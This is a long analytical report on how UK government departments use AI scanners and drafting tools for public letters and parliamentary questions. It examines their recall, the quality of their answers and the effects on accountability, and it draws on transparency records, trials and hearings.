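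Their feedback can even make recall worse. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold so that the scanner flags only the clearest cases, but it then also stops flagging some urgent letters. DWP reports "improved precision following iterative threshold adjustments". It may have checked that recall did not fall, and its daily review may have covered some unflagged letters, but it gives no figure for misses. The people who wrote the missed letters are unlikely to report them, since few would know that a scanner had assessed their letter.

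In February 2025 an MP asked how effective the Whitemail tool was. Western replied, without giving figures, that DWP had adopted it widely "due to its positive impact on customer experience".

### The Universal Credit scanner

DWP does publish a recall figure for another tool. People on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, write to their case manager through an online journal. Since at least 2024, software has scanned about two million of these messages a month for signs that someone may come to harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a transparency record from October 2025, gives the software's precision as 15.3% and its recall as 79.7%.

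The method, logistic regression, is older and simpler than BART. The software searches each message for certain words and phrases, each with a weight, and combines the weights into a probability. If the probability is above the threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's screen. DWP considered large language models but was not using one.

DWP points out that low precision is normal when searching for something rare. It does not publish the number of urgent messages, but as an illustration, if 10,000 of the two million messages were urgent, case managers would get about 52,000 red flags a month, nearly 8,000 of them correct, and about 2,000 urgent messages would have no flag. A bigger worry is that staff may stop hurrying to open red-flagged messages when five out of six turn out not to be urgent.

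The recall figure has a flaw that more data will not fix, because the specialist staff who marked messages as urgent had considered only those containing particular key words. DWP built the tool using 53,635 messages that these staff had marked as urgent, plus 5.35 million others. An urgent message without the key words went into the data as non-urgent, so the software learned to treat similar messages as non-urgent too.

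PublicTechnology said the 79.7% meant that the algorithm catches about four-fifths of all the messages it should flag. But if DWP measured recall against the same kind of labels, the figure covers only the urgent messages already found using key words. If there were 25 more urgent messages without a key word for every 100 of those, and the tool caught five of the 25, it would catch about 85 out of 125, and true recall would be 68%.

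The manual process had the same blind spot and took more than 24 hours, so the software may still be a clear improvement. DWP also has a dashboard to show when the model needs retraining, but the measures it names are accuracy and precision, and neither would give much warning if the model began missing more letters.

### Handwriting, spelling and second languages

AI probably misses letters from some people more often than from others. Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's top official, told MPs that AI can identify people who may need support from "what they have written and how they have written it", according to PublicTechnology, but the way people write can also hide what they mean.

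Handwritten letters go through an extra step, in which software converts the handwriting to text. If it converts "I can't cope" to "I can't copy", BART receives a harmless sentence. DWP says the conversion has "high precision" but gives no error rate, and it does not report results for handwritten and typed letters separately.

DWP names non-standard spelling as a risk for the Universal Credit scanner. The developers may have added to the problem by removing very infrequent words before training. These would include most unusual misspellings, so a misspelled plea for help may carry no weight. Dialect can also mislead the software. In Scots, "greeting" means crying, so software built only for standard English could treat "I've been greeting all week" as sociable. A French speaker might write "I have no more the force to live", which any reader would understand but a list of English phrases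 might not include.

These examples are made up, and DWP has published no figures on how often such things happen to people writing in dialect or a second language. Some evidence suggests, however, that language models cope better than older software with the way people write. Anderton describes a tool that matches the illnesses people enter on a benefit claim to DWP's official list. The older version compared spellings and was right 35% of the time. It turned "complex PTSD" into "coma" and a torn rotator cuff, a shoulder injury, into "termination of pregnancy". With a large language model, accuracy rose to 87%. DWP could plausibly improve the Universal Credit scanner by a similar amount if it also found better labels for training and testing.

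### Does ordinary casework catch the misses?

DWP responds that the Whitemail scanner "does not replace any existing services". Staff still deal with every letter in the usual way, so someone whose letter the scanner misses is no worse off than before.

This is a good answer if it is true in practice. In the example above, 200 people would get help sooner and the other 50 would wait as long as they always had. It would be unreasonable to switch the scanner off because it didn't help everyone. To miss none of them, the department would have to read all 25,000 letters right away, which it couldn't do before the scanner either.

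The answer weakens once the flags change how staff treat the rest of the mail. Western told the Commons that the approach meant post was "prioritised for those most in need", so letters without a flag may wait longer. In a letter to peers, DWP (2024) said that finding vulnerable people in the post now took "a day rather than weeks", so a person whose letter the scanner misses may still wait weeks.

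Staff may also start to assume that unflagged messages are safe. *Journal messaging*, DWP's guidance for Universal Credit staff, says that worrying messages "should automatically flag as urgent" and that staff must raise the alarm themselves if this has not happened. The instruction is sensible, but it asks staff to keep watching for messages that they have just read the software should flag.

In Universal Credit, software replaced the specialist staff who used to go through messages and flag them by hand. Case managers still review every message, flagged or not, and can add a flag. If the software misses a message that the specialists would have caught, the person who wrote it is worse off unless the case manager happens to open it in time.

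Casework can also fail without AI. In *Nazerine Anderson*, the coroner Butler (2024) described how DWP handled Anderson, a 52-year-old woman with a history of anxiety and depression whose benefit was under review. Her daughter asked DWP in writing to send all correspondence through her, because direct contact was seriously harming her mother's mental health. The request sat in a separate DWP computer system for four months. Staff did not act on it even after it reached the main system, and they kept contacting Anderson directly. She died in June 2023 after an overdose, though the coroner found that she had not intended to die.

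The coroner's account doesn't mention an AI scanner. One might have helped by picking out the daughter's letter in the first week, but somebody would still have had to act on it. The case is relevant because DWP relies on ordinary casework to catch what its scanners miss, and here that casework failed to catch a plain written request for months.

### Sampling the letters without a flag

The way to measure misses is to have people read in full a random sample of the letters that the scanner did not flag. Lawyers do something similar when they search large collections of documents for evidence. As *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out, recall covers the entire collection, whatever technology the lawyers use, so they need to know how many relevant documents remain among those they have not read. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion".

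*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. That is far too rough for urgent letters, because two points of the unflagged mail in the illustrative day would be 486 letters, almost ten times the number of misses.

In practice the estimate would be more precise than that, because the margin of error shrinks when what is being counted is very rare. A sample of 2,399 unflagged letters would contain about five urgent ones. If staff found exactly five, the true number of misses could reasonably be from 16 to 118 a day, which puts recall between 63% and 92%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a decent scanner from a very poor one. If ten such samples turned up 50 misses, the range would narrow to 75% to 84%.

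At two minutes a letter, one sample takes 80 hours to read, and all ten take one person about half a year. That is little work for a system that handles millions of letters a year, and the readers can get help to the writer of any urgent letter they find. Their samples should also include some flagged letters, unlabeled, so that the scanner's result does not influence their judgment.

DWP already does this when it looks for fraud. New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance payment, and a model picks out the requests most likely to be fraudulent. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, officials check these alongside a randomly chosen control group, without being told which requests the model selected. By comparing the two groups, the department found that the model is about three times better than chance at finding fraud.

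DWP samples its payments on a much larger scale. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) found that 91% of the department's benefit spending, which came to £311 billion in 2025–26, was subject to sampling for fraud and error. The sampling also picks up underpayments caused by official error, estimated at £1.2 billion, so DWP has experience of looking for people it has underpaid as well as for fraud.

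DWP has used such measurements to assess its fraud model. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the model picked out different groups with how often officials then refused the payment. The two did not match for some age groups and for people who were not UK nationals, and DWP decided to retrain the model. A sample of unflagged Whitemail, which DWP has not published, would allow the same kind of comparison between typed and handwritten letters, or between fluent and less fluent English.

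## Whether a drafted reply answers the letter

Suppose a father writes to the Department for Education because his daughter, who uses a wheelchair, has had no school place since September, and he asks what the department will do. Any email back is a response. It is also an answer if it explains what the department will do, or that it will do nothing and why. He has a resolution if his daughter starts at a school.

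He can get one of these without the others. The council might find her a place before anyone in the department opens his letter, giving him a resolution without a response. More often the department cannot solve the problem, because councils arrange school places, but it can still answer him honestly. So it is fair to expect a drafting tool to produce answers, but not to resolve every problem.

The 20-day target formally requires a substantive reply, but software can calculate the percentage on time from the dates the letter arrived and the reply left. To find out whether the father got an answer, somebody has to read his letter and the reply together. A tool that speeds up drafting will therefore improve the on-time figure even if its drafts answer nothing.

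### The Department for Education's drafter

The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter*, a transparency record of 16 December 2025, describes a tool that could write the first draft of the reply to this father. An official copies the body of his email into a text box. Software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the embeddings of passages from the department's briefing packs, where policy teams keep their standard lines. The closest matches go to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which drafts a reply email.

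The official can ask for a different tone or audience, and can edit the draft, rewrite it or throw it away. If it will do, the official pastes it into a new email, checks it again and sends it. Made Tech, a company that worked on the design, adds that the official first picks an AI assistant for the relevant subject. (In its own record, the department entered "No" under external supplier involvement.)

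The department gets about 1,000 queries a month that need a reply, and expects the final version of the tool to handle 80% of them. It estimates that drafting a reply takes about 30 minutes on average without the tool and one minute with it. On 800 letters, that would save nearly 390 hours a month, the work of two or three full-time officials.

The one minute can hardly include checking the draft. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, an official needs about two minutes just to read a 250-word letter and a 250-word draft once. If checking and editing take five minutes, the whole job takes six. That would still be a large saving, but the work would be five times faster than before, not 30 times faster as the department claims.

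The pilot used four briefing packs, on subjects such as apprenticeships and school admissions. The full version would use about 400, each of 20 to 200 pages, so policy teams would have to keep between 8,000 and 80,000 pages up to date.

The 800 letters a month are best treated as a plan, because drafting teams had not yet tested the tool when the department published these figures. The department told the trade newspaper Schools Week that the tool would support some types of public correspondence from early 2026, but it was unclear whether these would include formal complaints (*DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails*). In June 2026 Made Tech's website still described the tool as in private beta, meaning that only a limited group of staff could use it, and reported positive feedback from them.

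### Three letters that a sourced draft gets wrong

The department acknowledges that the model may make things up, and has restricted it to information from the briefing packs, which should prevent many inventions. But the software chooses passages by how close their subject is to the letter's, and a passage on the same subject can still be the wrong one to send.

Suppose a school cook writes in November to ask how much money her school receives for each free meal. The department raised the rate in September, but the briefing pack dates from June, so the draft gives her the old rate. An official won't find the error by checking the draft against the pack, because both give the same figure.

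The department's list of packs includes one on period products from October 2022 and one on English from August 2023. An old pack may still be accurate if the policy has not changed. But policy teams maintain the originals, while the tool searches converted copies stored elsewhere, so any update has to reach both. The department does not explain how or how often it refreshes the copies.

Suppose a head teacher writes that the attendance rules are going wrong. Because of the way schools have to record long absences, the council has fined three families whose children were in hospital. She asks whether the department knows about this and when it will change the rule. The briefing pack explains why attendance matters and describes fines as a last resort. The draft thanks her and repeats both points, even though she has just reported that fines are not being used as a last resort.

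As a safeguard, the tool returns "Sorry this information is not available within the briefing pack" when an email has nothing to do with the topics in the packs. The head teacher's letter and the pack are both about attendance, so the tool has no reason to return this message, even if the pack doesn't answer her question. People also send replies that address the subject of a letter without answering it, as Edward Davey did when he replied to letters about Horizon.

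A stricter safeguard would limit the model to articles written by experts, but its replies may then answer fewer of the questions people ask. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. A language model answered 287 questions twice, once using only about 670 articles that experts had written between 2011 and 2013, and once searching the web. Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, judged that the model answered the question 48.5% of the time with the old articles and 91.5% of the time with web search.

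In 87% of the failures with approved sources, the model returned a message that the articles did not contain enough information. When it did answer, the reviewers thought 87% of the answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% for web search. A department could use a tool like this safely, because an official who sees "not enough information" knows that a person needs to handle the letter. But the Icelandic questions were requests for information, and nobody has shown that a model would identify the head teacher's letter as a report that a policy is failing.

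Models do not decline so readily by default. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on British public services, using 22,066 questions and answers based on the government's website. The models rarely declined to answer, tended to give long answers, and varied greatly in accuracy. The department's tool should do better because it has briefing packs to work from, which these models lacked, but it will need firm instructions about when not to answer.

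Majithia and colleagues also point out that such questions are often extremely specific to the person asking. Suppose a soldier's wife writes from Cyprus. Her family will move back to England in March, she does not yet know where, and she needs two school places. According to the pack, parents apply through the council where they live. That is right for nearly everyone, but she does not live in any council's area. The pack may have a paragraph about forces families sixty pages later, but if that paragraph uses different words from her letter, the software may fetch the general rule and miss the exception.

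An official is more likely to catch this mistake than the old meal rate, because the word "Cyprus" is in the letter. But that helps only if the official reads the letter as carefully as the draft, which automation bias makes less likely.

### How far one faulty line travels

Suppose the tool drafts 800 letters a month, and 5% of them need the meal rate. If the tool uses the old rate, 40 people a month get the wrong figure, or 240 people if nobody notices for six months. Now suppose that 20 officials share the same letters equally and write every reply from memory. If one of them has the rate wrong, that official sends the wrong figure to two people a month, or 12 in six months.

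This comparison is a little unfair to the tool, because officials copied from the packs, and an out-of-date pack could lead all 20 to make the same mistake. But each had several chances to catch it. An official who spent half an hour looking through the pack might notice the date on the cover or remember an announcement in September. An official who is given a finished draft may never open the pack.

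Shared errors are easier to trace than scattered ones. Once somebody notices the old rate, the department can fix every later draft by correcting one passage, and it can find the 240 people by searching its sent mail for the old figure. The 12 letters from one mistaken official are all worded differently, and the department will probably learn of them only if the recipients complain. Language models can also add scattered errors, for example by misstating a correct line in a single letter.

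Tracing a faulty passage depends on records of which letters it went into. At the Department for Education, the official pastes the text into a separate email, so the draft may be stored in the tool and the sent letter in the mailbox. If the official reworded the faulty sentence, a search for the original wording will miss it.

The environment department, Defra, has built a proof of concept with this problem in mind. *Ministerial Correspondence* summarises a letter and drafts a reply from policy documents. The user chooses which documents to use, can see the sources, and can select a "persona" that sets the reply's tone and language. A history page keeps past responses for audit. Defra has published no results, so the quality of the drafts is unknown.

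### Tools that leave less to the model

Prosecutors and consular staff use tools that give software less control over the wording. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, a transparency record of August 2025, describes one that starts from standard letter templates. Fixed rules select the template where possible, and GPT-4 selects it otherwise. Software fills in details from the case management system, and the model turns legal language into plain English. Staff then review, amend and approve the letter in several stages.

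Thirty users had made 230 requests. The model had produced about 19,850 tokens (words or parts of words), an average of 86 per request, or roughly 65 words. So it seems to contribute at most a paragraph to a letter, with the template supplying the rest.

Because the facts come from the recipient's own case, a letter like the one to the soldier's wife is less likely. But a mistake in the case system will go straight into the draft, and simplifying legal language can change its meaning. For example, if a prosecutor decides that there is not enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, a plain English version that tells the victim there was no evidence is easier to understand but false. The Crown Prosecution Service compared the tool with manual drafting but has not published the results. It also deletes the data from the tool once a letter is final. This protects privacy, but anyone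 tracing an error has to work from the letters themselves.

The Foreign Office went further and left generated text out of the tool that matches consular enquiries to prepared answers. David Gerouville-Farrell, who worked on it, told Cavanaugh that the team did this "to remove risk", because a chatbot might invent things and put people in harm's way. In January 2025 the minister Catherine West told Parliament that the department was trialling the tool on GOV.UK, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The tool can still send the wrong answer, and a person whose situation fits none of the templates needs help from a member of staff.

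Cavanaugh reports that between 85% and 95% of users left the service by doing something it counts as a success, such as clicking on a recommended link. This shows that they got a response, but not that it resolved their problem, since people also click on links that turn out not to help. Cavanaugh also reports that the tool had suggested the correct answer in 95% of cases where people went on to speak to contact staff after getting a suggestion. That figure leaves out everyone who gave up or believed a wrong answer. The people it covers still wanted to talk to somebody, so for many of them a correct answer apparently did not resolve the problem.

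### The New Zealand trial

New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment has published scores for whole letters. Templer and Jackson, in *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes*, describe a trial that the ministry ran with academics from Victoria University of Wellington. The team tried three ways of instructing Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, on 30 cases. Seven people then used the best one to draft replies to a simple, a moderate and a difficult letter. Four of them had supporting documents, such as earlier letters and policy papers, and three did not. Experts and managers scored the drafts out of 30. The averages come to:

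| | Simple letter | Moderate letter | Difficult letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| With supporting documents | 28.3 | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| Without supporting documents | 18.0 | 24.3 | 23.3 |

The documents added ten points on the simple letter and only one on the difficult letter. The ministry's definitions suggest why. A simple letter asks a routine question that the ministry has answered before, or one the minister has already decided. Copilot can copy that answer from an earlier letter but cannot guess it. A difficult letter needs new thinking or concerns, for example, a complaint about the ministry's operations, and no document contains the reply. With seven people and one missing score, the results are only suggestive, but they fit the head teacher's case well.

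The assessors judged that all the drafts replying to simple and moderate letters were ready for sign-off when Copilot had documents to work from, but that difficult letters needed a person to guide the drafting. Drafting was four to ten times faster, although Templer and Jackson call this evidence anecdotal. Staff also found that Copilot was good at a sympathetic tone but "less good at saying 'no'". This is a serious weakness in official correspondence, because someone who receives a sympathetic reply without a clear refusal may keep waiting for help that is not coming.

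Two of the six criteria in the trial were whether the reply addressed the letter's specific concerns and whether it covered all the key points. The ministry's recommended checklist for human sign-off omits both and covers only factual accuracy, policy alignment, tone and portfolio scope. The reply to the head teacher about attendance would pass all four of these checks.

The ministry is extending the approach to other portfolios. It also planned to test, from November 2026, a system of AI agents that would handle a letter from beginning to end.

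### What recipients think of AI-written replies

The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) summarises an early test by Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University. Participants read several replies to a constituent's letter and rated how much they could trust the legislator. Generic boilerplate scored badly, while replies that AI had helped to write scored much better, particularly when a person had been involved.

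In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman, Jakesch and Kreps (2023) asked 120 people to act as a legislator's staff and answer three emails each. Those who received full drafts from GPT-3, a model that is now very old, finished in 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 16.4 minutes for those who wrote without help. About three-quarters of the words in the assisted replies came from the drafts, and in a quarter of cases the writer sent the draft unchanged.

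A separate group of 1,000 people then rated the replies for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Edited AI drafts scored 0.69, unedited ones 0.62, human replies 0.57, and generic automatic replies from real legislators 0.24. The human writers were not trained staff, and the letters were about popular subjects such as health insurance. The replies were also not sent on behalf of a real legislator, so nobody had to keep a promise made in a draft.

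Telling people about the AI seems to reduce goodwill somewhat. When Fu and colleagues added a label, the edited drafts' score fell slightly to 0.65, still above that of the human replies. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI. Departments therefore have a reason not to disclose it, but the New Zealand team recommended telling the public early because it expected a worse reaction if people found out later.

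Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, took 20 real exchanges from a Chinese message board where citizens write to local leaders, and had GPT-4o rewrite the officials' replies to make them clearer, politer and more empathetic. Each of 220 citizens rated six replies, half of them rewritten. On a five-point scale, the rewritten replies scored about a quarter to a third of a point higher for satisfaction, politeness, trust and the feeling of being heard, but only a tenth of a point higher for clarity.

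The officials had decided nothing new between the two versions, yet readers felt that the government had listened better. Some of the improvement may have come from added content, because the model was allowed to reassure people by outlining the steps being taken. If the official had not mentioned any steps, the added ones could amount to a promise nobody had made. Either way, a department cannot use satisfaction scores to find out whether its replies answer the letters. The participants were also rating replies to other people's messages, and someone who has waited a month to hear about her own child is likely to notice sooner that a warm reply has skipped her question.

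Expert readers can also miss weak sources when an answer is well written. In the Icelandic test, reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-search answers they read. Those answers did not score significantly worse than the others on readability or relevance.

### The case for drafting tools

Many people write to ask something that the department has already answered well, and the case for using a drafting tool on these letters is strong. Two parents who ask the same question should get the same answer, whichever official opens their emails, and a shared source makes that more likely. The prosecution service used to prepare letters by hand in Microsoft Word and thinks that copying information across could have caused errors. Its templates have mandatory fields, so a drafter cannot forget a required detail.

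A specific draft is also much better than the standard replies people often get now. The gap between 0.24 and 0.69 was by far the largest in the American experiment. If a department has time only for a standard reply, a draft that responds to the writer's own points would be an improvement, as long as it is accurate.

The strongest argument for the tool is that it could save time. The Department for Education hopes it will let staff concentrate on complex and high-priority work. If the department's estimates are right and all the time saved went to the 200 letters a month that the tool cannot draft, officials would have almost two extra hours for each. They could phone the council about the girl without a school place, or ask the policy team about the fines.

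Jen Persson, director of the campaign group Defend Digital Me, told Schools Week that "time and effort are rarely reduced in drafting correspondence". But drafting appeared to be faster in the two trials that measured or estimated speed, at least for simple letters. It is less certain how the saved time will be used. The department did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the tool would lead to job cuts. New Zealand officials were also concerned because analysts learn a subject by drafting replies about it. If the tool takes over the easy letters, fewer people may know enough to answer the hard ones.

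A department could check fairly cheaply whether its drafts answer the letters. The Icelandic team paid its reviewers about €10 per answer assessed. At that rate, comparing 100 letters a month with the replies sent would cost about €1,000. The reviewers could record separately whether each reply was accurate and whether it answered the question.

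## Questions from legislators and the minister's knowledge

An MP who asks the Foreign Secretary a written question about British prisoners abroad may get the same paragraph a member of the public would get by letter. But Parliament publishes the MP's version under a minister's name, which puts the minister on record and lets anyone compare the answer with what happens later. The question also puts the minister on notice, so she cannot later claim that nobody raised the matter. The Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), a submission from a charity that studies Parliament, adds that questions obtain information that is hard to get elsewhere and press the government to act.

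An MP's letter also gives notice, but it stays private unless somebody releases it. Neither a letter nor a question can force an answer. The Commons monitors how departments perform but cannot compel ministers to reply, according to *Parliamentary questions*, McCaffrey's (2026) comparison of legislatures for the Northern Ireland Assembly.

A public record also lets people judge a disputed answer for themselves. On 6 July 2026, at a hearing in the Procedure Committee's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026) inquiry, Sir Gavin Williamson said that the Foreign Office had given him untrue answers about Lord Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington. Aidan Liddle, who heads the department's parliamentary office, replied that officials had rechecked what they had told Parliament on the subject and found it accurate.

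### Sir Julian Lewis's request

On 13 January 2025, after press reports about the Treasury's triage tool, Sir Julian Lewis asked the government whether ministers would "at least be informed of the fact that concerns have been raised", even if they were not writing the replies to MPs. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, replied that ministers were "fully engaged" in corresponding with MPs and that he tried to do better than the ministers he had dealt with in opposition (Lewis 2025, *AI and Ministerial Correspondence*). He did not explain how a minister would learn of a concern that software had matched to a standard reply.

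Lewis did not set out the argument behind his request, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Parliament can hold ministers to account better if they know what MPs have complained about.
2. A letter gives a minister this knowledge only if its content, or at least the fact that it arrived, reaches her.
3. When people handle the letters, some of the content does reach her, because she reads a letter before signing the reply or because an official notices something worrying and tells her.
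4. Software that matches letters to standard replies removes some of these opportunities and puts nothing in their place.

The minister's knowledge matters. She is responsible for her department either way, but an MP who can show that she knew about a problem can ask why she did nothing. Still, it is easy to overestimate how much ministers used to learn from their mail. Edward Davey signed replies about Horizon that look like standard lines, and by his own account he relied on what officials told him. People can also keep facts from those who need them. Neither Australia's Robodebt scheme nor the Dutch childcare benefits scheme used a language model to write letters, yet Australian officials gave the ombudsman false assurances and the Dutch parliament received incomplete information.

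The premise that software replaces none of what it removes is the most open to challenge, because a triage tool could give the minister a weekly list of every MP who had written, with the subject of each letter. This would fully meet Lewis's request, probably more reliably than busy officials could. The list would still omit details nobody had thought to include, so the minister might know that six MPs had written about passports but not why. Whether automation leaves ministers less informed therefore depends on what each department sets its software to report to them.

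Lewis followed up in writing, asking the Cabinet Office what assessment it had made of how AI replies would affect MPs' ability to hold governments to account (Lewis, *MPs' Access to Ministers' Private Office Staff (3)*, 2025). The minister Abena Oppong-Asare answered on 7 March that the implications "will form part of the Government's ongoing considerations" (Parallel Parliament, *Members*, 2025). She did not mention any completed assessment, and the future tense suggests there was none.

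### What the government says about AI in its answers

In early 2025 parliamentarians also asked whether departments used AI to answer written questions. Feryal Clark for the science department, Western for the Department for Work and Pensions and Baroness Smith of Basildon for the government as a whole gave nearly identical replies. They said that staff had AI tools to help with drafting, that policy officials reviewed every response and that ministers signed it off. Western added that whoever holds the software licence must review what the tool produces.

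On 15 April, Baroness Smith, who leads the House of Lords, used the same wording to answer two different questions. One asked whether the government used AI to answer written questions, and how much. The other asked what assessment ministers had made of this use and whether it affected the integrity of the answers. Both replies began by explaining that the government had no specific policy but that staff had AI tools. The first questioner learned that AI was available but not how much staff used it, and the second didn't learn whether anyone had assessed its effect. Officials were reusing wording like this long before AI, so the repetition isn't evidence that a machine wrote the answers.

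In February 2026 she gave a plainer answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). The government does not collect data on the proportion of answers that staff research or draft with AI, and it has a general AI playbook but no cross-government guidance specific to parliamentary questions. Without data on which answers involved AI, the government cannot easily find out whether those answers are wrong more often than others.

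The lack of data also makes it hard to reconcile the Foreign Office's statements. In March 2025 its minister Catherine West said it was "possible that officials have used Copilot" to help draft answers (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2025). In April 2026 another Foreign Office minister, Seema Malhotra, said staff routinely used AI to do research and put information into standard templates, but not to draft policy advice (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). In July she told the Procedure Committee, "we do not use AI in the answers".

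All three statements could be true. The department may have stopped using Copilot for drafting, or Malhotra may not count research as part of the answer. But if an official gets the facts from an AI tool and then writes the answer by hand, the tool still influences what Parliament hears.

### How the Foreign Office answers a question

The Foreign Office told the committee about its process because it had been so slow to answer MPs' questions. Between December 2024 and November 2025 it answered 38% of named day questions (those for which the MP sets the date) and 55% of ordinary ones on time. This was the worst record of any department, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Chair to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026). By June 2026 the department was answering over 90% on time.

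Staff in the parliamentary office start sorting the overnight questions at 6 or 7 am. They check whether anyone has asked something similar before and whether one answer could serve several MPs. They then ask the relevant policy team for an outline, which usually comes back by the end of the first day. A drafting team turns the outline into an answer and sends it to the minister's private office, sometimes with background notes. The minister's special advisers, who are political appointees, look at it next. The minister then approves it, edits it or sends it back, ideally a day before the deadline. The whole process can take up to three days for a named day question and five days for an ordinary one.

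At least four people or teams may therefore see a new question before an answer goes out, which is more attention than most letters from the public get. The weak point is the last step, which falls mostly to a few people. Two ministers have answered 62% of the department's questions since the 2024 election, and Malhotra says she often clears hers at one in the morning.

The dawn triage matters most for what the minister learns. If staff decide that a question is new, it goes to the people who know the facts, but if they decide that it repeats an old one, they can propose the old answer. Malhotra said that staff check whether anything has changed since the old answer, but she did not make clear whether the policy team, which would know, takes part.

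This is also where the department wants to use AI. It expects a new case management system in early 2027, because the present one was built mainly for letters and freedom of information requests. AI would search past questions and suggest groups, and people would still make the decisions. There is a good case for this, because software can search thousands of old answers more thoroughly than a tired official can early in the morning. Malhotra also pointed out that when several people draft answers to the same question, the answers may differ by mistake.

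### More "I refer" answers

Ministers answer a repeated question by writing "I refer the honourable Member to" an earlier answer. They can also refer the Member to another document. In April 2026 an MP asked the Leader of the Commons, Sir Alan Campbell, for his assessment of whether the quality of answers affects the number of questions. Campbell referred the MP to four paragraphs of the government's submission to the Procedure Committee and added that quality matters as much as speed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026).

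Malhotra told the committee that the number of "I refer" answers at the Foreign Office had risen by about 39%. She gave no starting number or period, so it is unclear whether the department now relies on them more. She also told the hearing that questions had risen by 68% from the previous year. If both figures cover the same period and department, "I refer" answers have fallen by about a sixth as a share of the total. But the committee had earlier put the growth in the department's questions at 17%, which would mean the share has risen by about a fifth.

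Referring an MP to an earlier answer is sensible if that answer was good. It saves money, and the original may contain more than a hurried new draft would. But Williamson told Malhotra that MPs often repeat a question because the first reply was inadequate, in which case an "I refer" answer sends them back to the same inadequate reply. Malhotra said that she reads all of these answers alongside the questions and adds to them if needed.

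An exchange at the same hearing shows how a poor answer might spread. An MP had asked whether the Foreign Office had paid a particular lobbying firm since July 2024. Malhotra's published answer named two government websites that list contracts and added that departments publish payments over £25,000. Sir Christopher Chope, a member of the committee, had tried the websites and found them "impenetrable". He pointed out that the MP had asked about any payment, not only large ones. Malhotra defended the answer as signposting but promised to look at how easy such searches are. The department says people wrote this answer without AI. If next year's software reuses it as the established answer to questions about payments, more MPs will have to search the websites for something the department could have answered with yes or no.

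### What fewer redrafts could mean

Special advisers and ministers at the Foreign Office used to send back about 14% of draft answers, but by the end of the 2024–26 session they sent back about 5%. Malhotra cited this as a sign that drafts had improved. She said, plausibly, that staff find similar earlier answers sooner and know better what each minister wants, and that drafts arrive with more time for review.

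The same drop could come from lighter checking. Suppose staff produce 1,000 drafts, 140 of them have a serious fault, and the minister finds all 140. She sends back 14%. If staff improve and only 50 drafts are faulty, she sends back 5%. But she would also send back 5% if 140 drafts were still faulty and she was too busy to notice more than 50 of them. The committee would see the same 5% in both cases, but in the second, 90 faulty answers would go on the public record.

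Malhotra also said she often edits a draft herself instead of asking for a new one. Those corrections don't count as redrafts, so her checking may be more thorough than the 5% suggests. "I refer" answers would lower the figure too, because a minister has already approved the wording.

Other departments' figures are hard to compare. The Department for Education's overall redraft rate fell from 28% in late 2025 to 23% in early 2026, while the share sent back by ministers rose slightly to 12%, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Josh MacAlister OBE MP* (2026). Its drafts may be worse than the Foreign Office's, or its ministers may be stricter. To find out which, a department could record how many drafts ministers change themselves and have someone outside the drafting team compare a sample of published answers with the questions.

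### Two questions that differ by one word

The Commons already uses AI to find repeated questions. Its Table Office, whose clerks check questions against the rules before departments see them, got this feature in May 2026. Nick Smith explained on behalf of the House of Commons Commission that it lists earlier questions at least 80% similar to a new one, and that staff decide what to do (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026).

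Under the rules, an MP may not repeat a question that a minister has already answered unless circumstances have changed. It is hard to object to a tool that catches repeats, which clerks used to find through ordinary searches and memory. Dr Farrah Bhatti, who runs the Table Office, told the Procedure Committee on 10 June that one MP had submitted 16 questions in a day, seven of which duplicated the same MP's earlier ones.

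Similar wording doesn't always mean the same question, however. Suppose two MPs ask about prisoners in Ruritania, an imaginary country:

- *March:* To ask the Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs, whether British officials have **requested** access to every British national detained in Ruritania.
- *June:* To ask the Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs, whether British officials have **obtained** access to every British national detained in Ruritania.

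Each question has 25 words, and 24 of them are the same, so by a simple word count they are 96% similar. Nearly half of each question is the formal opening, which is the same in every question to this minister. Suppose officials asked to see all 30 prisoners and Ruritania refused access to six. The correct answer to the March question is yes, and the correct answer to the June question is no. If the minister replies in June, "I refer the honourable Member to my answer of March", the reply is not false, but it omits the six prisoners whom no British official has seen. A family reading it could easily take it as a yes.

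A repeated question can need a new answer even if its wording is identical. Suppose the June question repeats the March one word for word, but Ruritania has arrested four more Britons since then and officials have not yet asked to see them. The answer has changed from yes to no. The exception for changed circumstances is meant for this situation, but only the department can tell that the old answer is out of date, because the MP may not know about the arrests and the clerks cannot look in the Foreign Office's files.

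In August 2026 Kevin Hollinrake, an MP, asked what assessment the Commission had made of the Commons tool's accuracy. Smith replied in September that the Table Office finds the tool helpful for spotting "identical or near identical text duplicates", and that staff still use the older search tools and make the decisions (UK Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026). He gave no error rate and did not explain how the tool measures similarity.

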